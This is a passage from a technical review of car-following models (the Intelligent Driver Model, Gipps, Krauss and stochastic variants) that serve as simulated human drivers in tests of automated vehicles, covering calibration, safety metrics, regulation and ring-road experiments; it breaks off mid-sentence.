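# Modelling human drivers in simulated tests of automated vehicles: parametric, data-driven and hybrid car-following models

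## How simulated human drivers are used to test automated vehicles

Car-following means choosing how hard to accelerate or brake behind another vehicle in the same lane. Researchers have written mathematical models of it since the 1950s, mostly to study congestion and road capacity. Developers now also use these models in computer simulations that test automated vehicles, which are vehicles driven by software. The rule or program that drives the other cars in the simulation is called a human-driver model.

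The choice of driver model can change the test result. An automated vehicle will look safer in calm, regular traffic than among drivers who tailgate and brake late. If the simulated drivers are unrealistically reckless, the test will fail a vehicle that would have coped well on a real road.

### Why road testing is not enough

Fatal crashes are rare per mile, so it takes an enormous number of miles to measure how often they happen. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how many. If a vehicle gets through any given mile without a failure with probability R, then it gets through n miles with probability Rⁿ. To claim the reliability R with confidence C, a tester therefore needs

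$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

miles without a single failure. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle does no worse takes 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover in about 12.5 years.

That figure assumes the vehicle kills nobody during the test. If deaths do occur, estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Ordinary crashes are much more common, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough to measure their rate. Driverless taxi fleets have grown well past 100 cars since 2016, which shortens the time needed, but they drive most of their miles after release, and an approval test has to be done before release.

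Simulation helps make up for the shortage of real-world test miles. In *Enhancing SUMO simulator for simulation based testing and validation of autonomous vehicles*, Kusari, Li and colleagues (2021) list its advantages as control, repeatability and scale. A tester can stage the same emergency thousands of times, changing one detail each time. They also point out that the background vehicles in SUMO, a widely used open-source traffic simulator, behave in a predetermined way, without the variability of real traffic. A useful human-driver model has to react to whatever the automated vehicle does, including things no human driver did in the recordings used to build the model. It also has to produce dangerous behaviour about as often as people do, and for similar reasons.

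Approval authorities accept simulation evidence if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is sound. Two rules on this were in force in 2026. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to validate their simulation tools against physical tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on fully automated vehicles, provides criteria for assessing results from "virtual toolchains", meaning a simulator and everything connected to it. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved two broader texts, Regulation 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to combine simulation with track tests and real-world trials, using virtual tools that meet credibility criteria. An amendment to the global text, summarised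 in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The drafters put more weight on safety management, a reasoned safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to their co-chair in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulation 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, later than UN News expected, because the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, a common method for qualifying virtual test environments, which Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* says supports the UN rules but does not replace them. The human-driver model is part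 of the toolchain, so manufacturers must presumably document its limitations too.

### One step of the simulation

A traffic simulator advances in short time steps, often a tenth of a second long. At each step, it takes every modelled vehicle, called the follower, and finds its leader, the vehicle ahead in the same lane. It then reads the follower's speed, the gap from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, and the closing speed, which is the follower's speed minus the leader's.

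Suppose the follower is doing 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the leader 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a gap of 20 m. The closing speed is 5 m/s. The simulator passes these numbers to the human-driver model, which might be the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the most used car-following equation, or a neural network, or a table of recorded behaviour. The model returns an acceleration, say −2 m/s². Over the next 0.1 s the follower's speed drops to 24.8 m/s and it travels

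$$25 \times 0.1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 2.49 \text{ m}.$$

The leader travels 2 m at constant speed. The gap is now 19.51 m and the closing speed is 4.8 m/s, and the routine repeats with these values. A well-designed simulator computes every vehicle's acceleration from the same snapshot before moving any of them, so the order in which it processes the vehicles does not affect the results.

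The automated vehicle runs in the same loop, but its own software controls it instead of a human-driver model. In the package that Kusari and colleagues built around SUMO, the software under test receives a table of neighbouring vehicles' positions and speeds and returns two accelerations, one along the road and one across it. The package then moves the vehicle and ends the run if the vehicle has hit something or left the road.

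Two other common measures are space headway and time headway. Space headway is the distance between the two vehicles' front bumpers, so it equals the gap plus the leader's length. Time headway is the space headway divided by the follower's speed. With a leader 5 m long, the follower in the example has a space headway of 25 m and a time headway of one second.

A driver is following when the vehicle ahead, called the leader, is close enough to influence the driver's choice of speed. When there is no leader, or the leader is far away, the driver is in free driving and approaches their preferred speed. Real traffic has no clear boundary between the two, so researchers who classify recordings as following or free driving have to choose a threshold, and their choice affects the resulting models.

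A driver model can be run in open loop or closed loop. In an open-loop run, the leader replays a recorded trajectory and the model drives only the follower. This makes scoring easy, because the recording also shows what the real follower did. In a closed-loop simulation, all the modelled vehicles respond to one another, so errors can build up. An acceleration that is wrong by only 0.1 m/s² for ten seconds puts a vehicle 5 m out of place and leaves its speed off by 1 m/s. The vehicle behind reacts to that error and passes its own error further back. A good open-loop score therefore does not guarantee realistic traffic in closed loop. Testing an automated vehicle still requires a closed loop, because recorded cars cannot react to it. If the automated vehicle brakes where the original car did not, the recorded car behind will drive through it.

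### Measuring danger without a crash

Crashes are rare in simulation too, at least when the simulated drivers behave reasonably. Researchers therefore count near misses, which requires a way to measure how close the vehicles came to crashing. Two such measures appear often in work on car-following.

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, which gives the seconds left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed. In the example above, it is 20 / 5 = 4 s. The European Commission's approval rule uses essentially the same definition. Gap and space headway are easy to confuse because many papers call both "headway", and using space headway here would give 5 s instead of 4. TTC can also miss the danger of following too closely, because it is infinite whenever the follower is no faster than the leader, even for a car 2 m behind another at motorway speed.

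The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the constant braking that the follower needs in order to match the leader's speed before the gap closes. The derivation is short. Write Δv for the closing speed, g for the gap and d for the braking rate, and let the leader hold its speed. The closing speed falls to zero after a time Δv/d. It falls steadily, so its average over that time is Δv/2, and the follower gains Δv²/(2d) on the leader. Setting this distance equal to the gap gives

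$$\text{DRAC} = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2g}.$$

For the same two cars, DRAC is 25 / 40, or about 0.6 m/s², which is light braking. If the closing speed is instead 20 m/s and the gap is 80 m, TTC is still 4 s, but DRAC rises to 2.5 m/s². The second driver has the same time to react but needs to brake four times as hard, so the two measures can rank the same pair of situations differently.

Some papers omit the factor of two. *EnduRL* (Poudel, Li and Heaslip, 2023) studies how automated vehicles, which it calls "robot vehicles", can smooth out congestion. Its formula divides the square of the closing speed by the gap, which doubles every deceleration value. A driver who braked that hard would match the leader's speed after using only half the gap. Comparisons within the paper are still valid because every value is doubled, but its values can't be compared directly with another paper's figures or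 a fixed danger threshold.

### Variation, and what counts as realistic

Human driving varies in two ways. Driver heterogeneity means lasting differences between drivers, such as one habitually keeping a time headway of one second and another keeping two. Within-driver randomness is variation in what the same driver does in the same situation, because attention wanders or pedal control is imprecise. The two are hard to tell apart in recordings pooled from many drivers, since consistent drivers with different habits can produce the same spread of headways as identical drivers whose behaviour varies over time.

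To model heterogeneity between drivers, a simulator has to give each vehicle its own parameters at the start and keep them fixed. To model randomness within a driver, it has to vary that driver's behaviour during the run. An automated vehicle following a consistently timid driver can learn what to expect within a minute or so, whereas an erratic driver may do something unexpected at any time.

Kusari and colleagues report an early study in which Kesting and Treiber fitted the IDM and a rival equation to radar recordings and traced more of the remaining error to variation within drivers than to differences between them. This finding fits poorly with Kusari and colleagues' own remedy, which is to draw a set of parameters for each vehicle only once, when the simulator creates it.

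A driver model can be realistic in two senses. It can reproduce a single trajectory, keeping its speed and its gap to a given leader close to those of the recorded driver. It can also reproduce a whole distribution, so that over many hours its accelerations, gaps and near misses occur about as often as they do on the road. A model can do one without the other. One that always predicts the average response will score well on single trajectories but almost never brake hard. Replaying recorded accelerations in random order would match the distribution of accelerations exactly but produce absurd driving.

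In safety testing, the distribution of accelerations matters a great deal, especially its extremes. Poudel and colleagues compared simulated accelerations with recorded ones. In their simulation, which used a randomised IDM at default settings, 92% of accelerations lay between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s². In I-24 MOTION, a set of trajectories recorded on an interstate highway in Tennessee, 68% did, and the rest extended to about 3 m/s² in either direction. By this comparison, the standard simulated driver accelerates and brakes too gently, though how much depends on how reliable the recorded extremes are.

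### Where the recordings come from, and why accelerations are noisy

Researchers record trajectories mainly by fitting cars with instruments or by observing a stretch of road from outside the vehicles with cameras or laser scanners. Kusari and colleagues used data from 50 of the 98 sedans instrumented for a US Department of Transportation project in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The equipment logged each car's motion and its distance to the vehicle ahead. Before calibration, which means choosing a model's parameters so that its output fits the recordings, they discarded lane changes, stop-and-start driving and urban driving near intersections. Such filtering is normal and makes the fitting cleaner, but the model is then fitted without data from some of the situations in which people crash.

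Instrumented cars yield long records of few drivers. Cameras catch everyone who passes, but they measure position only, and the analyst has to work out speed and acceleration from it. This is where the noise comes in. The usual estimate of acceleration at reading k uses three successive positions:

$$a_k \approx \frac{x_{k+1} - 2x_k + x_{k-1}}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

Suppose each position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, which would be accurate for a pole-mounted camera. In the finite-difference formula for acceleration, the errors in the numerator combine to √(1 + 4 + 1) × 0.1, or about 0.24 m. At ten readings a second the denominator is 0.01 s², so the acceleration error is about 24 m/s², whereas emergency braking on a dry road reaches perhaps 8 to 10 m/s². The raw accelerations are therefore mostly noise, and more frequent readings make them worse because the error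 grows with the square of the sampling rate. At one reading a second the acceleration error would be only 0.24 m/s², but the readings can miss much of the braking and accelerating that happens between them.

Errors in successive video frames are usually correlated, which makes the real figure smaller. Analysts still smooth the data before using it, typically by averaging over a window of time, and this removes real events along with false ones. A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second appears, after averaging over one second, to have braked at no more than 3 m/s². A shorter window preserves such brief braking but also leaves in spikes caused by measurement error.

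Smoothing therefore affects the extreme values, which are the data a safety test most needs. A model that reproduces "real" hard braking is partly reproducing the effect of the chosen filter. The middle of the distribution is much less sensitive to smoothing, so a comparison such as 92% against 68% is more reliable than any statement about the hardest braking in a dataset, though residual noise can also widen the middle slightly.

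### The ring road

One test bed avoids most of the complications of real roads by using a single circular lane with no entrances, exits, traffic lights or overtaking. Every driver follows another vehicle, and the effects of a driver's actions eventually travel around the circle and back to that driver.

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues published an experiment of this kind with 22 real cars on a flat circuit 230 m round. The cars began evenly spaced and at the same speed. A jam appeared roughly ten minutes after the start, according to *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009), which gives detailed data on how it formed. One driver slowed slightly, the next reacted a little late and slowed a little more, and the disturbance grew as it passed from car to car, though nothing on the road had caused it. The jam then moved backwards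 round the circuit as cars left its front and others joined its rear.

The same research group repeated the experiment on a larger scale in a cleared baseball stadium. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013), students drove between 10 and 40 identical cars around a 314 m circle at a target speed of 30 km/h. A laser scanner in the middle of the circle recorded the cars' positions at a resolution of 0.16 m, whereas in the earlier experiment the group had read positions off video by hand, to within about half a metre. Traffic flowed with 25 cars or fewer, and jams formed with 28 or more. The jams travelled backwards at about 20 km/h, much as they do on expressways. The critical density was therefore between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre, which is below the density of just under 0.096 in Sugiyama's experiment with 22 cars on 230 m.

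Those results come from the second day and a few warm-up runs. On the first day, speeds did not fluctuate more as the circle filled, even with 40 cars on it. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to the drivers' extreme caution and excluded that day's main sessions from the analysis. That is defensible, since they wanted to locate a critical density. But the excluded sessions are at least as interesting to anyone modelling drivers, because the road and the cars were the same and only the manner of driving seems to have changed.

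The ring has since become a standard scene in simulation, usually with 22 vehicles. A researcher can fill it with copies of a human-driver model to see whether a jam forms, then replace one copy with an automated vehicle to see whether the jam dissolves. A model can pass the first check while badly misrepresenting the variety of human driving, because jams depend on whether its following rule amplifies small disturbances. When Poudel and colleagues filled the ring with IDM vehicles and briefly slowed one, stop-and-go waves formed, with speeds swinging between 2 and 8 m/s. Yet the same simulated drivers' accelerations fell far short of the recorded range.

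## The Intelligent Driver Model, one equation for following

All the drivers on Poudel and colleagues' simulated ring followed versions of one formula, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published it in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, to explain how jams form on German motorways. They fed it detector readings from the two ends of a stretch of road up to 13 km long, then compared the simulated congestion with readings from the detectors in between. They could reproduce the main types of jam by changing a single parameter from place to place. Their simulated drivers were all identical, and the study did not consider crashes.

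The IDM has since become the most cited car-following model, with 3,458 citations by May 2025, according to *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). Much of that use, including the simulation of human traffic around automated vehicles, is well outside what its inventors built it for.

### The equation

Write v for the follower's speed, g for the gap and Δv for the closing speed, as before. The follower's acceleration is

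$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{g^*}{g}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where g* is the gap the driver would like to have at that moment:

$$g^* = g_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The 1 in the bracket stands for full acceleration, a, and the other two terms reduce it. The speed term, (v/v₀)^δ, is small until the driver nears the desired speed v₀. With the usual exponent of 4, it removes a sixteenth of a at half the desired speed and about two thirds at 90% of it. The gap term, (g*/g)², is the squared ratio of the desired gap g* to the actual gap g. When the two gaps are equal, this term cancels a completely. When the actual gap is half the desired one, it subtracts four times a, so the driver brakes.

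The desired gap has three parts: a fixed distance g₀ that the driver keeps even at a standstill, a distance vT that grows with speed, and an allowance for closing speed. The allowance is negative when the leader is pulling away.

| Parameter | Meaning | Driving that reveals it | Value in 2000 | Example below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | desired speed | cruising on an open road | 120 km/h | 30 m/s |
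| T | desired time gap | steady following | 1.6 s | 1 s |
| g₀ | minimum gap | standing or creeping in a jam | 2 m | 2 m |
| a | maximum acceleration | pulling away | 0.73 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | approaching a slower vehicle | 1.67 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| δ | how late acceleration fades | nearing the desired speed | 4 | 4 |

Most papers call T a time headway, but it is strictly a time gap because it leaves out the leader's length. Treiber and colleagues chose the original value of a to represent everyday acceleration, not the most the engine could manage. With that value, a car takes 45 seconds to reach 100 km/h, while an average car can do it in 10 to 20.

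The word "intelligent" in the name refers to braking. Suppose the follower is approaching a stationary obstacle. To stop in time it needs a constant deceleration of v²/(2g), which is the DRAC for a leader at rest. When the closing speed is high, the last part of g* outweighs the others and the equation reduces to braking at roughly

$$\frac{1}{b}\left(\frac{v^2}{2g}\right)^2.$$

If the comfortable deceleration b is 1.5 m/s², a driver who needs to brake at 1 m/s² brakes at only 0.67, so the required braking rises towards b. A driver who needs to brake at 3 m/s² brakes at 6, so the required braking falls towards b. This correction depends on the square in the gap term. With a first power, the driver would no longer brake harder than required in an emergency, and Treiber and colleagues note that collisions would follow.

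### A worked example

Take the values in the last column of the table and a follower doing 20 m/s (72 km/h). The speed term is (20/30)⁴, or 0.198. Behind a leader at the same speed the desired gap is 2 + 20 = 22 m. If the actual gap is 25 m, the acceleration is

$$1 - 0.198 - \left(\tfrac{22}{25}\right)^2 \approx +0.03 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

so the driver more or less holds station. At 100 m the gap term nearly vanishes and the acceleration is about +0.75 m/s².

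Now put the gap back to 25 m and let the leader do 15 m/s. The closing speed of 5 m/s adds 20 × 5 / (2√1.5), or 41 m, to the desired gap, which becomes 63 m. The acceleration is

$$1 - 0.198 - \left(\tfrac{62.8}{25}\right)^2 \approx -5.5 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

That is very hard braking for a situation with a TTC of 5 s and a DRAC of only 0.5 m/s². The cause is that the allowance multiplies the closing speed by the driver's own speed, so at motorway speeds even a modest closing speed produces a large desired gap. Simulated in steps of 0.1 s, with the leader holding 15 m/s, the braking eases to about 2.5 m/s² within half a second, and the follower loses 3 m/s over the first second.

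The equation can therefore produce hard braking, so the mild accelerations that Poudel and colleagues found in IDM traffic must partly reflect mild situations. Where everyone follows the same cautious rule and nobody cuts in, a driver seldom finds a much slower car 25 m ahead. Positive acceleration, however, is limited to 1 m/s² with these values, because the bracket can't exceed 1.

### Safe speeds: Gipps and Krauss

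An older approach, which Peter Gipps published in 1981, sets a speed instead of an acceleration. The driver chooses the highest speed from which it would still be possible to stop behind the leader if the leader braked to a halt. In a simplified version, both vehicles brake at b, and the follower starts braking after a reaction time τ. If the leader's speed is v_l, the follower can stop in time as long as

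$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le g + \frac{v_l^2}{2b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_{\text{safe}} = -b\tau + \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 + v_l^2 + 2bg}.$$

With a reaction time of 1 s and the same b and 25 m gap as above, the safe speed is 20.3 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s and 15.9 m/s behind one at 15 m/s. In the second case, a driver travelling at 20 m/s has to slow by about 4 m/s within one reaction time, which is also hard braking.

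Krauss's model, the default in the SUMO simulator, uses a similar safe speed and then slows the driver by a random amount. Treiber and colleagues credit both models with realistic, accident-free driving but note that traffic in these models no longer becomes unstable without random fluctuations. The IDM can produce stop-and-go waves without randomness. Its acceleration also changes smoothly, whereas Gipps's rule switches between separate formulas.

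### Fitting the equation to recorded drivers

Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, fitted the IDM to three drivers in Stuttgart. Each had driven a car with a forward-facing radar through rush-hour traffic for between 250 and 400 seconds. The procedure is an open-loop run, in which the simulated follower starts at the recorded gap and speed and then drifts away from what the real driver did. A search program then looks for the parameters that keep the drift smallest. One of their measures of drift is the relative gap error

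$$E = \sqrt{\left\langle\left(\frac{g_{\text{sim}}-g_{\text{rec}}}{g_{\text{rec}}}\right)^2\right\rangle},$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the whole run. An error of 5 m counts as 100% when the real gap was 5 m and as 5% when it was 100 m, so this measure favours parameters that get close following right. Measuring the error in metres gives more weight to long gaps. For one of the three drivers, switching from relative to absolute error cut the fitted time gap from 1.51 to 1.26 s and raised the minimum gap from 2.6 to 3.4 m. The driver and the recording were the same in both fits.

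Fitting to speed instead of gap causes more trouble, because the leader largely determines the follower's speed. A simulated driver who stays 10 m too far back at the right speed has no speed error. For this reason Treiber and Kesting (2014), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, reject speed errors, which are insensitive to T and g₀. Gap errors constrain both gap and speed, because nobody can keep the right gap for long at the wrong speed. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016), which uses the NGSIM trajectories filmed on American roads, reports that, relative to each driver's own variation, drivers differ from one another much more in their gaps than in their speeds.

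A third option is to compare accelerations moment by moment, without simulating a trajectory. Treiber and Kesting tried this on one of the Stuttgart recordings and got a maximum acceleration of 0.51 m/s² and comfortable braking of 1.47 m/s², roughly the reverse of the 1.39 and 0.65 m/s² from the trajectory fit. They trust the trajectory fit more, partly because accelerations derived from speed readings are very noisy. Noise matters much less for the trajectory fit, whose results barely changed when they kept only one reading per second or smoothed the data over as much as a second.

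No method can recover a parameter that had no effect on the recorded driving. In two of the three Stuttgart recordings the traffic never cleared, and the fitted desired speed reached the search's upper limit of 70 m/s, about 250 km/h. When Treiber and Kesting removed the limit for one of these drivers, the fitted value rose to about 1,000 km/h. Such values do no harm as long as the simulated driver stays in a queue.

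The same problem affects b, where it is more serious for a safety test. The 0.65 m/s² above came from a recording with only one approach to a slower vehicle, during which the driver braked at about 0.5 m/s². Ordinary following provides little evidence of how a driver reacts when closing fast on another car. Data cleaning can make these gaps in the evidence worse. Kusari and colleagues, for example, discarded stop-and-start driving before fitting the IDM, although g₀ and a show up most clearly in that kind of driving.

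Unsurprisingly, parameters fitted to one recording fit others poorly. The best IDM fits to the Stuttgart drivers had errors of 11% to 29%. When Kesting and Treiber applied the first driver's parameters to the third driver's recording, the error rose from 13% to 41%. They still called the model robust because the errors after such transfers were of the same order as those of the original fits. A tripled error is large for testing purposes, but the comparison can't show what caused the increase, because the recordings differed in both driver and traffic.

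The 2008 study is also Kusari and colleagues' source for the view that variation within drivers matters more than differences between them, but its direct evidence is slim. One driver stopped at three red lights and left gaps of 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 m. Because the IDM has a single minimum gap, it would show an error of about 8% during those stops even if it matched everything else perfectly. This shows a real limitation of an equation that always gives the same response to the same input, but three stops by one person can't establish how much drivers differ from each other.

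Despite these difficulties, the IDM compares well with other car-following models. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2021 comparison by Punzo and others in which Gipps's model reproduced gaps slightly better, while the IDM did well on gaps, speeds and accelerations together. The IDM's parameters are easy to interpret, so a tester can make a driver more aggressive by shortening T. The model also needs little computing power. In 2000, an ordinary workstation could already simulate about 100,000 IDM vehicles in real time.

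### Reversing cars and infinite speeds

If a stationary follower is closer to its leader than the minimum gap g₀, the equation makes it reverse. With g₀ = 2 m and an actual gap of 1.5 m, the acceleration is a(1 − (2/1.5)²), or −0.78a. Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* that this happens for any choice of parameters. Lane changes and slip roads can easily create such a gap. If an automated vehicle squeezes into a slow queue, the simulated car behind it might roll backwards, which would make the manoeuvre look safer than it was.

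The speed term uses an even power, so it stays positive when the car is reversing and keeps pushing the speed down. Once the car is reversing faster than its desired speed, this push strengthens as the car speeds up in reverse, and the speed reaches minus infinity in a finite time. This took about 1.06 seconds in one run by Albeaik and colleagues, which began with a gap of 1 m and used a desired speed of 1 m/s, far below any normal road speed. Their general proof also requires a low desired speed, below about 1.2 m/s with the usual T and g₀. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the same could happen at higher desired speeds, but plain reversing is the more likely problem in practice.

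Albeaik and colleagues compared several repairs:

- Treating negative speeds as zero stops the car from reversing. The underlying speed variable still goes negative, though, and has to climb back to zero before the car can move, so the follower sits there long after the leader has gone.
- Capping the braking as well keeps every quantity finite, but the follower can then drive straight through its leader.
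- Fading out the gap term as the speed approaches zero works, at the price of an extra function to tune.
- Setting the acceleration to zero whenever the car is stationary and closer than g₀ also works and needs no tuning.

The last two repairs gave almost the same average gaps in their tests. Popular simulators such as SUMO just clip extreme values in the code. Two programs that nominally run the IDM may therefore behave differently in the tight situations that interest a safety tester.

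Other oddities appear within the normal range. Chen and Bai (2023), in *A Sigmoid-based car-following model to improve acceleration stability in traffic oscillation*, point out that a driver with a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and a minimum gap of 2 m will set off at 2.25 m/s² with a stationary car only 4 m ahead. Near the desired speed the trouble is the reverse. Setting the acceleration and closing speed to zero gives the gap at which an IDM driver settles:

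$$g_e = \frac{g_0 + vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}}}.$$

For the driver in the worked example, the equilibrium gap is 24.6 m at 20 m/s but 87 m at 29 m/s, because the denominator approaches zero as the car nears its desired speed. Chen and Bai studied three cars driving at high speed on a motorway and found instead that gaps varied widely with little effect on speed. Their modified equation reduced the gap error by 47% when cars were starting up and by 30% in stop-and-go traffic.

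### How disturbances grow along a line of cars

Errors in simulating one driver carry over to the next, so a model that fits single pairs of cars tolerably may still get a queue wrong. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014), in *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, tested this with 25 cars on a 3.2 km stretch of suburban road in Hefei, China. The front driver held a steady speed, the others drove normally without overtaking, and satellite receivers logged every car ten times a second. The team calculated the standard deviation of each car's speed over time to measure how much its speed varied.

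This figure rose from the front of the line to the back. The rise was almost linear when the front car was slow. At higher speeds it was concave, with each car adding less than the one before. In simulations with the IDM the curve was convex, with small increases at the front and larger ones further back.

The two shapes could come from different ways that drivers pass on a disturbance. If every driver amplifies the disturbance ahead by 10%, it grows as 1.1ⁿ after n cars, which is a convex curve. If every driver instead adds an independent wobble of the same size, the variances add up and the standard deviation grows as √n, which is concave. Real drivers presumably do some of both. Convex growth can't continue forever, because speeds can't fall below zero or rise above some maximum.

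Jiang and colleagues ran the IDM with nearly its original parameters plus a little noise, and did not fit it to their drivers. The mismatch in size is therefore weak evidence against the model. The difference in shape is harder to dismiss. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) reports concave growth in another experiment, in which drivers were told to follow closely, and *Empirical analysis and simulation of the evolution concavity of traffic oscillations* (2015) finds a similar pattern in nine disturbances from the NGSIM recordings. The cause of stop-and-go waves is still disputed, however, as *Noise-induced instability of uniform flow in single-file traffic systems* (2026) acknowledges.

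The Hefei drivers' behaviour also did not fit a basic assumption of the IDM, that each steady speed has one matching gap. One driver followed a car at about 25 km/h with a spacing of around 15 m for nearly three minutes. The spacing then varied and rose above 30 m, although neither car's speed had changed much. When Jiang and colleagues let T vary at random during the run, the simulated growth became concave and close to the measured curve.

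When testing an automated vehicle, the shape of the curve matters as well as its height. Suppose a tester tunes the IDM until the 25th car fluctuates as much as it did in Hefei. The IDM's convex curve would then meet the concave Hefei curve at both ends but lie below it in between, so an automated vehicle in the middle of the line would face calmer traffic than it would among human drivers.

Tuning strongly affects these waves. At very low speeds, IDM traffic is stable only if a is at least g₀/T². With the original values that threshold is 0.78 m/s², just above the original a of 0.73, so small disturbances grow. Zhou and colleagues say that an a above 1.5 m/s² suppresses the waves under almost any plausible settings, and that a larger b also helps. Treiber and colleagues found that a larger b has the opposite effect. The formula supports their finding, since a larger b shrinks the allowance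 for closing speed and makes drivers brake later.

### Can a model that never crashes test safety?

Zhou and colleagues argue that the IDM, like any other collision-free model, is unsuitable for evaluating safety because it avoids collisions by design. They don't develop this beyond one sentence, but the reasoning is simple. If simulated drivers can't cause a crash, the number of crashes they cause will always be zero.

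Albeaik and colleagues proved that under the IDM the gap never closes completely as long as the leader doesn't reverse and the equation still has a solution, but their proof allows unlimited braking. Suppose an automated vehicle travelling at 15 m/s cuts in 5 m ahead of the driver from the worked example, who is travelling at 25 m/s. The driver must brake at 10 m/s² to avoid a crash, which is about the limit of what tyres can deliver on a dry road. The IDM gives roughly 670 m/s². In a simulator that caps braking at 8 m/s², the two cars collide, so the tester learns that the cut-in was dangerous.

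The guarantee also depends on instant reactions. When Kesting and Treiber fed the IDM delayed information, short delays made almost no difference to the fit, but the simulated driver crashed once the delay approached the fitted time gap. The IDM also doesn't prevent the vehicle under test from hitting someone else, so IDM traffic can still show whether an automated vehicle keeps a safe distance or copes when the car in front brakes. Zhou and colleagues' verdict is too broad, since they themselves cite work by Joerer and others that used modified IDM-based simulators to estimate collision probabilities at junctions.

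The IDM cannot reproduce crashes that begin with human inattention. An automated vehicle might, for example, mistake a shadow for an obstacle and brake from 20 m/s to a stop at 8 m/s². The driver behind has the IDM's settled gap of 24.6 m and can brake equally hard. Both cars need the same distance to stop once they are braking, so the follower avoids a crash only if it travels less than 24.6 m before it brakes. A driver who reacts in one second travels 20 m and stops with 4.6 m to spare. A driver who is looking at a phone and takes 1.5 seconds travels 30 m and hits the automated vehicle. An IDM driver always starts braking in the next time step, so the simulation would never record a rear-end crash from this fault.

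## Adding randomness and driver differences to the equation

With fixed parameters, the IDM always returns the same acceleration for a given speed, gap and closing speed. Real drivers respond differently from one another, and the same driver can respond differently to the same situation. Researchers who want to keep the equation mainly introduce this variation by adding a random term to the acceleration, giving each simulated driver different parameters, or letting a driver's parameters change during the run.

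### Random acceleration

Treiber and Kesting (2017) took the first approach in *The Intelligent Driver Model with Stochasticity*, adding white noise to the IDM's acceleration. The noise at any moment is independent of the noise at every other moment, and an intensity Q sets its strength. Acting alone, the noise would give the car's speed a variance of Qt after t seconds.

A simulator that works in steps of Δt has to draw each random acceleration with a standard deviation of

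$$\sigma = \sqrt{Q/\Delta t}.$$

The random draws must be larger when the time step is shorter, because more of them cancel out over the same period. If a program keeps their standard deviation σ fixed, shortening the time step makes the simulated traffic calmer.

Even weak noise changes how traffic behaves. Without it, a line of IDM drivers with stable parameters smooths out any disturbance and returns to steady driving. Treiber and Kesting found that white noise causes oscillations even in this stable range, according to the literature review in *Stochastic factors and string stability of traffic flow* (2022). With noise, every driver adds a small disturbance, which is one way to produce the concave growth of oscillations that Jiang and colleagues measured in Hefei. Zhou and colleagues list noisy versions of the IDM among the models that reproduce such experiments.

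Treiber and Kesting also tried action points, where the driver holds the same acceleration until it differs noticeably from the value the equation gives. This also reproduced the observed fluctuations, so we can't tell from a good match whether real drivers are imprecise with the pedal or just ignore small changes.

Random noise that changes the speed only slightly over several seconds can still produce large accelerations in individual time steps. For example, noise with an intensity of 0.1 m²/s³ would make the speed drift by only about 1 m/s in 10 s, but with steps of 0.1 s the random accelerations would have a standard deviation of 1 m/s². About one step in forty would then show braking harder than 2 m/s², even in steady following. The speeds may look realistic, but human drivers don't work the pedals this way, and most of the sharp braking a tester counted would be noise.

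White noise makes each simulated driver's behaviour vary randomly over time but creates no lasting differences between drivers. It also represents inattention poorly, because the driver still responds in the next time step.

### Errors that last for seconds

How long an error lasts matters as much as its size. Suppose a simulated driver's acceleration is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², drawn afresh every 0.1 s. Each error changes the speed by about 0.05 m/s. After 10 s there have been 100 of them, and because they are independent their variances add up, so the speed is off by about

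$$0.05 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.5 \text{ m/s}.$$

If the driver instead presses the pedal slightly too hard for the whole 10 s, with a constant error of 0.5 m/s², the speed ends up off by 5 m/s and the position by 25 m, compared with a position error of about 3 m when the errors are independent. In the intermediate case, where the correlation between errors fades with a time constant of one second, the speed is off by about 2.1 m/s. In all three cases the IDM would correct part of the drift, because a driver who gets too close slows down.

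Real errors do persist. Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, worked with HighD, a set of trajectories extracted from drone videos of German motorways. When they compared a well-fitted IDM with a human driver's recorded acceleration, the differences were strongly correlated from one moment to the next. They therefore added an error term e(t) in the form of a Gaussian process, which is a random curve whose values at nearby times are similar. A common way to specify that similarity is

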